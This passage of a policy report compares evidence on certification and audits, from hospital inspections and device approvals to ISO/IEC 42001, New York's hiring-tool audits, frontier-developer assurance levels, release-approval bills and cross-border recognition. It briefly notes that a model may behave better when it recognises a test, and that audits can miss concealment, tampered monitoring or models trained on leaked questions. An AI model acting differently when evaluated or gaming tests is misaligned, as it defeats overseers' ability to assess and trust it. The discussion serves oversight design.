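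Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied 1,984 American hospitals in the weeks around unannounced inspections by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor. Patients admitted during the visits were significantly less likely to die within 30 days than patients admitted in the weeks before and after. The study compared each hospital with itself, and hospitals could not choose the inspection dates, so differences between hospitals cannot explain the result. Staff apparently took more care during the visits. This suggests that outside scrutiny can save lives, but that part of the effect may end when the inspectors leave.

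The most favourable result for the certification of organisations comes from workplace safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety. They combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

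Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To separate this difference from the effect of certification, researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

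BSI, which sells such certificates, overstates the research when it says the benefit was proved "conclusively". BSI reports that the sample had roughly 300 certified workplaces. A company may also seek certification as part of a wider safety drive, for example under a new manager, and matching cannot remove the effect of that drive if the data do not record it. The estimate is still more convincing than a simple comparison, because it accounts for certified workplaces having been safer to begin with.

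For AI, this result is most relevant to quality management standards such as EN 18286. A factory can count its injured workers and change its procedures, but an AI provider will learn as much from its quality system only if customers report the software's errors.

### Certified security products

Common Criteria is an international scheme under which independent laboratories check the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (*sec-certs*, 2023) collected the records of 5,356 certificates and used software to match the products with a public American database of security flaws. They tuned the matching until nearly 90% of a checked sample was correct.

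Janovsky and colleagues found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe flaws. They also describe critical flaws in products certified at high assurance levels. One of these flaws, ROCA, let attackers recover secret keys. A certificate therefore does not guarantee security.

The study has no uncertified products for comparison, so it cannot show whether certification lowers the number of flaws. The measure is also biased in an unknown direction, because researchers may examine well-known certified products more closely and find more flaws in them, while flaws in obscure products are not recorded in the database.

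Common Criteria certificates also assume stated conditions of use. Janovsky and colleagues cite an analysis of a version of Windows that was certified on the assumption that its users were well managed and had no hostile intent. An attack by a hostile user would be a real incident but outside what the laboratory had checked. Anyone who counts incidents with certified AI will need to record whether each system was the certified version and was used under the certified conditions.

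### The cost of waiting

A review can also do harm by keeping a good product from people who need it. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, weighed this harm against the value of testing coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. They used monthly data on prices and sales to hospitals in the United States and Europe from 2004 to 2013.

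| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to a doctor, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Arrival of stents sold in both markets | 10 months earlier | |
| Stents with a published clinical trial | 20% (sold only in Europe) | 85% |
| Average patients per published trial | 280 (sold only in Europe) | 1,313 |

European doctors could use some stents while American trials of them were still running. Their use of those stents rose and became steadier over time, as if they were learning from the trials, but their use of stents that weren't in American trials showed neither pattern. Doctors learned practically nothing from everyday use, because nobody systematically linked the stents to patients' outcomes.

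Grennan and Town built an economic model of how much testing regulators should require. In the model, Europe would do best with trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than it required, even after counting the delay and expense. The longer trials would have raised the total benefit to European patients and manufacturers by up to 3% to 7%. American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy.

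The model estimates a stent's quality from doctors' choices, not from deaths or heart attacks. Both regions already required safety checks, so the study cannot estimate the value of those checks. Patients also had good alternatives, since those who could not get the newest stent could get an older one. Where no alternative exists, waiting does more harm, and the model's optimal trial is shorter.

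In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the median gap between European and American approval was one month for devices that used the 510(k) route and 36.3 months for those that went through a new premarket approval, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Part of that gap may be due to companies choosing to apply later in America. Rogers cites a survey of 204 firms, which put the average cost at $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one with premarket approval. Most of the firms were young, so established companies may spend less.

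Some products never reach the market because review is too expensive, and counts of incidents or delays don't include them. When the FDA moved device types out of premarket approval, patent filings and device submissions rose by 140% to 315%. When it stopped requiring 510(k) clearance for other types, prices of the medical procedures that used them fell by about 32%. The lower prices directly benefit whoever pays for the procedures, while patents are only an indirect measure of benefit to patients.

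Whether a review prevents more harm than its delay causes depends on the product's benefits and how long the review takes. Suppose a tumour-detection program would save 100 lives a year if it works, but has a 10% chance of a serious defect that would cause 200 deaths a year and take two years to discover. If a review finds such a defect 70% of the time, it prevents 0.1 × 0.7 × 400 = 28 deaths on average. A ten-month delay would lead to 0.9 × 100 × 10/12 = 75 deaths on average, more than the review prevents. A three-month delay would lead to about 23, fewer than the review prevents.

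These numbers are invented, but they show why an assessor's speed matters as well as its strictness. Time in a queue, such as the one that followed Europe's 2017 device rules, adds to the harm from delay without producing any evidence about the product. A few months' delay would harm the public much less for the shopping centre's cameras than for the tumour software, so a longer review of the cameras is easier to justify.

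Monitoring after sale could replace some of the testing before sale. Grennan and Town estimate an upper limit of 15% to 18% on the gain, assuming that monitoring is free and as informative as a trial. Regulators would first need records of outcomes, which Europe lacked for stents.

### The studies compared

The last column rates how well each study can show whether certification reduces incidents. A low rating is not a criticism of a study designed to answer another question.

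| Study | Certified product or organisation | Comparison | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Products: new medical devices | Approved first in the EU or first in the US | 2.9 times the hazard of alerts and recalls if first in the EU | Moderate: similar devices, but makers chose where to launch |
| Dubin and colleagues | Products: US medical devices | Premarket approval or 510(k) | 2.7 times the hazard of recall after premarket approval | Weak: riskier devices get stricter review |
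| Rogers | Products: established device types | Before and after lighter rules, with control groups | No clear change after leaving premarket approval; fewer serious events after losing 510(k) review | Moderate: good design, doubtful early data, safer types only |
| Grennan and Town | Products: coronary stents | EU and US testing requirements | Longer trials worth their delay in Europe | Good on testing against delay; no measure of incidents |
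| Lee and colleagues | Products: AI medical devices | With or without reported validation | 2.8 times the odds of recall without it | Weak: all devices authorised |
| Ren and colleagues | Products: AI medical devices | With or without information on a clinical study | 1.39 times the hazard without it; could be no effect | Weak: all authorised, only 43 recalled |
| Lam and colleagues | Organisations: US hospitals | Private accreditation or state review | No significant difference in deaths | Weak: both groups had outside checks |
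| *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* | Organisations: Mexican hospitals | Before and after accreditation, with controls | No significant overall gain | Moderate: patients may have changed too |
| Barnett and colleagues | Organisations: US hospitals | Weeks with and without an unannounced visit | Fewer deaths during visits | Good on inspection; silent on lasting effects |
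| Viswanathan and colleagues | Organisations: US workplaces | Matched certified and uncertified sites over time | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses | Moderate: certification was voluntary |
| Janovsky and colleagues | Products: security hardware and software | Certified products with each other | Some requirements go with fewer flaws | Weak: no uncertified products |

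## Voluntary AI certificates and audits of frontier developers

The AI Act does not require outside assessment of hiring software, so any AI certificate that a provider of such software displays comes from a voluntary scheme. The best-known certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the company, not the software. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models face separate audits, some promised and some required by law. Some members of Congress also want to require these developers to get permission before releasing a model.

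### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate asserts

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes with which an organisation develops, supplies or uses AI. The organisation must assess its AI risks, study the impact on people where an AI system could seriously affect them, and improve its procedures over time. An accredited certifier audits the organisation against these requirements. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

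The audit does not establish that any particular system is safe. Suppose the hiring software's provider writes in its impact assessment that the tool may mark down older applicants, and its managers record that they accept the risk. The company could still earn the certificate, because the standard leaves contracts, context or the law to define which risks are unacceptable. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI that controls machines, suggests that auditors leave the certifier's finding unchanged and add a separate technical diagnosis of the system.

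A buyer should also read the scope printed on the certificate, because a company can certify the division that runs its customer chatbot and leave out the one that sells hiring software.

Little evidence exists on what the certificate achieves. Accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, as *LAAF* (2026) notes.

### The rules for its auditors

In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Some certifiers had therefore started work before it was published. The standard adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it to judge a certifier's competence.

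The final draft that ISO circulated in January 2025 contains the main additions. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses and make a preliminary visit to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. Certifiers sell such services. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, for example, offers training, a pre-certification assessment and the certificate. An auditor on a preliminary visit can tell the client that a procedure is missing but not how to write it, and a client who is paying for help will probably ask for more advice than that.

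The audit team must collectively know the client's technology, such as image recognition, and its field of use, such as fraud detection. The certifier sets the length of the audit from the number of people who work on the client's AI, then adjusts it for other factors. This headcount is a reasonable measure of how much organisation there is to examine, but it doesn't reliably show how dangerous the AI is, because six engineers can build a system that screens a million applicants.

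Certifiers also need insurance in proportion to their clients' turnover. According to the draft, this insurance covers damage from organisational failings under ISO/IEC 42001 but not product liability, so it would be of little use to an applicant who was treated unfairly because of the software.

The Commission cited EN 18286, the European quality management standard, in October 2026. According to Modulos, which sells compliance software, the standard's sole purpose is to get each product to conform to the AI Act. The law sets the objectives under EN 18286, whereas a company using ISO/IEC 42001 largely chooses its own. The two are easy to confuse because European standards bodies have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which iTeh Standards lists for sale as *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). The "EN" means only that a standard is European and does not give it a presumption of conformity.

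### Schemes that examine a system

Several voluntary schemes publish criteria for individual AI systems. Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and later made its software free. IEEE, the engineers' association, runs CertifAIEd, which covers the ethics of a product. AIUC-1 is a 2025 standard for AI agents, from a company that also arranges insurance for them. The Fraunhofer catalogue, which Autischer and colleagues used on their emotion-recognition system, starts with a risk rating for each of six areas, so that assessors can concentrate on those where a failure would do most harm.

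| Scheme | Object | Assessor | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Accredited certifier | Audit of procedures and records |
| AI Verify | One AI system | Usually the company itself | Software tests of fairness, robustness and explainability, plus process checks |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | One product or service | Assessor trained by IEEE, with a separate certifier | Review of evidence on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy |
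| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the company's controls on it | Outside auditor | Simulated attacks and failures, repeated every quarter |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | One AI system | Anyone, including the developer | Questions that call for measurements, documents and a written argument |

AI Verify sets no pass mark, so customers learn nothing about the result when a company reports using it. AIUC-1 is the strictest of these about change after certification, since an agent that passed in January must undergo new tests by April. Its link to insurance could also correct the usual conflict of interest, because an insurer that certifies a bad agent will pay for the damage. This works only if the certifying company keeps a good share of the risk instead of passing it all to other insurers.

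### New York's audits of hiring tools

Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

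These audits cover only race and sex, and they do not show whether the tool works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. An app that assigned scores at random would do very well in a bias audit because it would treat every group alike.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that says its recruiters make the real decision can post nothing, and an outsider cannot tell it from one that ignores the law. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse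 results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged the responsible city department's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the department handled complaints inconsistently and made few checks on its own initiative. The department has accepted most of the audit's recommendations.

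The AI Act would avoid part of this problem because its register of systems that providers consider exempt gives authorities a list of companies to question, whereas New York has no such list.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can do. A developer may run dozens of versions at once, for customers it cannot foresee, so it is hard to say what a certificate would cover. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the developer and stating how much confidence each audit deserves, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

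| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several model versions from outside, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; full safety documents; staff interviews | Faults in whatever they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
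| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

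An AAL-1 auditor might report that they found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that they had repeated the developer's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-4 is the only level at which the auditor assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

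A January 2026 paper recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the company behind AIUC-1, and would gain from more auditing. The levels are still useful to a sceptic because each comes with a list of what it cannot detect, unlike an ISO certificate or a CE mark.

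### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. The developer may guard its public product well but let its own researchers use a riskier version. It may switch on a new tool or loosen a filter soon after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may carry them out in small steps when a customer builds it into an agent. And if thieves copy the model's parameters from a poorly secured server, they can run it without the safeguards the auditor tested.

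The argument is based on reasoning and examples rather than data about audits. But the Boeing 737 MAX case supports it, because nobody involved had assessed MCAS as a complete function.

For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want continuous checks. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changed. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to make a finding lapse. Providers face the same difficulty with "substantial modification" under the AI Act.

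An audit of the whole company does not show buyers how well a model performs a particular task. A hospital that wants to use a model for patient letters could read a favourable report on the developer's security and decision-making and still not know how well the model handles those letters. Much of the report will also be confidential. Such audits can supplement product assessments but cannot replace them.

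### Audits and approvals in American law

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

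Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

A critical audit does not necessarily stop a release. The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would go further and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Schiff also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026). Congress has not passed the MONITOR Act or either of the two main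 competing bills.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Auditors hired by the companies | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Requires an audit, not a permit |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Government review before release | No formal veto |
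| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposal | Federal evaluations | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Federal evaluations | No release without approval |

Even without a licensing law, the government has already held up model releases. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and got a "green light" for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, five senators asked the administration in August what standards it uses to decide that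 a model is too risky.

### Whether release should need approval

The strongest reason for approval is that some releases are irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and no authority can recall the copies even if an auditor later discovers that the model helps people make weapons. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* therefore proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, screen models before release. The events of mid-2026 add a more practical reason. If the government is going to restrict models anyway, a law could at least make the criteria public and give developers a way to appeal.

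Opponents can reply that the tests are too immature to base such a decision on. A short assessment misses abilities that take skill to draw out, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. With tests this weak, a regulator could justify refusing almost every model if developers had to prove safety, but would have to approve almost every model if it had to prove danger itself. It is easier to defend a narrower rule, under which the regulator refuses approval when testers demonstrate a listed dangerous ability and the developer's safeguards fail to contain it. That rule would miss dangers nobody had listed, but it would not require proof that a model is harmless.

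Delay is a serious drawback when models also help with medical research or with repairing insecure software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a release gate constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, favors a competitive market of verifiers. Competing verifiers might shorten the queue, but developers could look for the most lenient one. A legal deadline would also limit delay, provided that a model is not approved by default if CAISI misses it. Developers could meanwhile offer a limited preview, as OpenAI did.

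Approval could also protect the companies that are already ahead, because waiting for it is harder on newcomers. An established developer can sell its previous model until the new one is approved, while a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. The fees would matter less. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The computing power for such a run probably costs tens of millions of dollars, so a $1 million assessment would add a few per cent at most.

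A rule about release also doesn't cover the period before release, when only the developer has the model. Its staff may use the model for months to write code and run research, and someone could steal it. A long approval process would extend this period. Congress could instead require approval before internal use, but the regulator would have to decide with even less evidence. Continuous audits suit these risks better, because auditors inside the company could see a model before customers do. Illinois's annual audits will help less, even if they cover internal use, because a developer can train and start using several new models between audits.

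## Whether one certificate could be accepted in several countries

A certificate from a German notified body does not allow a provider to sell the same AI system in the United States or Japan. Governments accept one another's approvals for cars and some security products, but only after spending years agreeing on rules and checking each other's assessors. No such agreement covers AI in general, and the countries with large AI industries disagree on whether outside assessment should be compulsory.

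### What the maker of one device would save

Countries can align their rules by adopting the same standard, accepting test reports from each other's laboratories, or accepting each other's certificates and approvals. Doing one does not commit them to the others. In February 2026, for example, the FDA based its quality rules for device makers on ISO 13485, the international standard that European makers also follow. It still inspects factories and does not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of an inspection.

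Suppose the maker of the tumour-detection software wants to sell it in three countries. In each, it would spend €200,000 on a test plan and documents that follow local rules, €400,000 on tests, and €150,000 on the audit and review.

| What the three countries share | Plan and documents | Tests | Audit and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €600,000 | €1,200,000 | €450,000 | €2,250,000 |
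| A standard | €200,000 | €1,200,000 | €450,000 | €1,850,000 |
| A standard and test reports | €200,000 | €400,000 | €450,000 | €1,050,000 |
| A standard, test reports and certificates | €200,000 | €400,000 | €150,000 | €750,000 |

With these invented figures, the maker saves most when countries accept each other's test reports, but a company with cheap tests and slow reviews would gain more from having its certificate accepted.

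An authority can have good reasons to refuse a foreign test report. Scars from tuberculosis can look like tumours, so a tumour-detection program tested in Denmark might raise many more false alarms in a country where tuberculosis is common. The maker could run a smaller local test and reuse the rest of its evidence.

### Cars under the 1958 agreement

The 1958 United Nations vehicle agreement goes furthest in requiring countries to accept each other's certificates. A country that applies one of its regulations must accept type approvals that other members grant under it, without asking for more tests, documents or marks. A headlamp approved in Japan therefore needs no second test in Spain. Members choose which regulations to apply and may keep their own rules as an alternative.

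The agreement gives members several ways to check each other. Testing organisations must meet common requirements, and an authority must, on request, send another member the information behind any approval or refusal. If a member finds that an approved product breaks the technical rules, it can ban sales until the maker fixes the fault. The authority that approved the product must withdraw its approval if the fault remains after three months, or six at most.

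The United States is not a member because its car makers certify their own vehicles, so it has no approvals to exchange. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Worldwide level*, this difference led to a separate agreement in 1998. That agreement produces common technical rules that each country writes into its own law, but it does not require any country to accept foreign approvals. In August 2025, the EU and the United States said in a joint trade statement that they intended to recognise each other's car standards, but the statement does not oblige any authority to accept a car.

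The new UN regulation on automated driving will test whether the 1958 system works for AI. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States among the regulation's supporters. Unless enough members object by the end of January 2027 to block it, those that apply the regulation will have to accept each other's approvals of driverless cars.

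Unlike a headlamp, which works the same way in every country, an automated driving system has to obey local traffic rules. One proposal on lane-keeping systems would require manufacturers to summarise how they assessed the traffic rules of each territory where the system can be active. The approving authority would have to notify the other authorities at least 30 days in advance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the associations of car makers and parts suppliers oppose compulsory notice but would share the safety documents and a list of territories.

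Authorities could also apply the new regulation differently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September 2026 that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Two authorities could therefore issue the same approval after examining different things. The European Commission has proposed harmonising audits of manufacturers' safety management and mutually recognising the resulting certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Members would benefit from settling both points before they have to rely on each other's approvals.

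### Aircraft, device makers and security products

An aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States has applied since 2011. It lets EASA rely on most of the FAA's findings about an American airliner and examine only selected points, but EASA still issues its own certificate. For some simpler parts, each side accepts the other's approval directly. The two agencies had worked together for years before the agreement and had similar rules.

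That trust failed over the 737 MAX. EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did, then carried out its own review and test flights. It allowed the MAX back in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. Unlike the FAA, it let pilots silence a false stall warning. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. The agreement stayed in force because it had left EASA free to do its own review and to ground an aircraft. An agreement on AI would need to give regulators the same freedom, since an assessor abroad may miss a fault that appears only in local use.

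Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share only the audit of a medical device maker's quality management system. Under their Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one audit covers ISO 13485 and each country's additional rules. The regulators jointly supervise the auditing companies, and each decides how to use the report. The FDA uses it in place of a routine inspection but still reviews the device. Canada made the programme compulsory for most device makers in 2019. The EU is only an observer, though its notified bodies may take MDSAP reports into account when planning their own audits.

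Members of the Common Criteria arrangement accept each other's certificates for security products and periodically check each other's certification schemes. Until 2014, they recognised evaluations up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. They now generally recognise them only up to the second, unless members have jointly written a detailed specification for that type of product. Deeper evaluations depend more on the assessor's judgement and are harder for another country to reproduce. A member can also refuse a certificate on grounds of national security.

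### How an international standard becomes European

CEN has the Vienna Agreement with ISO, and CENELEC has a similar agreement with IEC. The European bodies can develop a standard jointly with their international counterparts, adopt a finished one unchanged, or adapt it. If their members approve the text, it becomes a European standard, and the national standards bodies must publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act only once the Official Journal has cited it.

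The European Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit the law, but those for AI often do not. In September 2024, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO/IEC because of the "specificities of the European context".

JTC 21 also wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286, instead of using ISO/IEC 42001. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the act. One obstacle was that a company using ISO/IEC 42001 selects its controls from a list, whereas a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), also defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, and its notes name the AI Act. A committee writing an international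 standard could hardly adopt that definition.

A provider certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse much of its work. In *EN 18286*, a presentation for the certifier BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) find a high overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 in areas such as management responsibility, planning and documentation. They find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that corresponds to the act's rules on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. BSI would benefit from selling both certificates, but an annex to the enquiry draft of EN 18286 also maps the two standards to each other.

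iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* shows that JTC 21 sent the unchanged text of ISO/IEC 42001 to public enquiry in November 2025 as a separate proposed European standard, so JTC 21 did not reject it altogether.

### What Article 39 allows

The European Commission's *Article 39* allows an assessor established outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if the EU has concluded an agreement with the assessor's country. The assessor must also meet the requirements of Article 31, such as independence and competent staff, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

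With such an agreement, a laboratory in Tokyo could assess the shopping centre's face identification system for the European market. The laboratory would have to apply the AI Act, because the article does not make a certificate under Japanese rules valid in Europe. The provider would need less travel and translation and might have a shorter wait, but it would still need a separate assessment for any other country that requires one.

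Under Recital 127 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission should actively pursue mutual recognition agreements. The EU has such agreements with countries including Japan, Australia and the United States, but they cover only listed product sectors and predate the AI Act. Past experience suggests adding AI would be slow. The EU and the United States included medical devices in their 1998 agreement, but that part never came into operation. The EU and Switzerland recognized each other's medical device certificates until May 2021, when new EU device rules took effect before the two sides had updated their agreement. Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative in the EU to keep selling there.

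A foreign assessor does not need an agreement if it sets up a company in a member state and applies for designation there. BSI did this in the Netherlands for medical devices when Britain was leaving the EU. The new company needs competent staff of its own, so this route suits large certifiers better than small specialist laboratories.

### Where five governments stand

| Country | Official document | Position on outside assessment |
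|---|---|---|
| Britain | Roadmap for third-party AI assurance, September 2025 | Voluntary; favours certifying individual assessors as a first step |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | No general duty and no penalties; government guidelines are to reflect international norms |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Voluntary, but providers of high-impact AI must try to obtain certification, and public bodies are to favour certified products |
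| China | National security standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025 | Supports the security assessments that regulators require before many public services launch |
| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Federal testing and voluntary standards, with no general duty |

South Korea's law is the closest to the EU's in singling out high-impact uses, but it does not create a compulsory certificate that the EU could accept in return. China requires checks before launch, but they cover matters that a European assessor would not examine, such as forbidden political content. The United States wants American approaches to shape international standards. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI testing centre in June 2025, it tasked the centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

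The same differences appear in work on driverless cars. China told a UN meeting that its national rule builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The American regulator NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. Japan wants to examine whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need separate requirements, because investigators may be unable to trace the cause of a crash.

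A country can accept foreign assessments without an agreement, as Britain does. Since 2024, it has let makers of many products, including toys and lifts, sell in Great Britain with the CE mark, with no end date. If such a product contains high-risk AI, British buyers will benefit from the EU's checks even though no British law requires them. However, a country that does this has no vote on the rules, and its own exporters get nothing in return.

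### What countries could share first

Terms are the easiest to share, and ISO/IEC published a common AI vocabulary in 2022. Logging is also a good candidate, because a record of a camera match, with its time and confidence score, can have the same form everywhere. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, shows ISO/IEC and JTC 21 working on separate standards for both logging and human oversight. If the two bodies do not align their drafts, providers may have to keep two sets of records.

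Countries can also share a test method while setting different limits. For example, one government could accept a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 while another requires 1 in 100,000. The provider would need only one test to know where it could sell the system.

Protected rights are harder to align. Under European law, a hiring criterion that disadvantages one group may count as discrimination even if the employer did not intend it. In April 2025, the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing similar rules. American employers also routinely collect data on applicants' race, which European data protection law restricts, so a bias report prepared in one jurisdiction may lack figures needed in the other.

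Governments will also keep some tests secret. An evaluation of whether a model can help build weapons may draw on classified knowledge, and developers could train a model to pass if the questions leaked. Another government would have to trust the result without seeing how the testers reached it.

Countries will probably agree first on common requirements for assessors. ISO/IEC already has a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026 members of the 1958 vehicle agreement voted to require organisations that audit management systems to meet ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for such certifiers. These rules are easier to agree on because each country can still decide what is safe enough.

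Shared audits of providers could follow, modelled on MDSAP, with ISO/IEC 42001 as a common core and each country's legal duties added. This would take several years even if negotiations began soon, because regulators would first have to agree on how to supervise the auditors. Cross-border acceptance is likely to come sooner for driverless cars than for other AI, since the 1958 agreement already obliges members to accept one another's approvals. It will probably come last for hiring software, because neither the EU nor the five governments in the table generally require an outside certificate for it that another country could accept.
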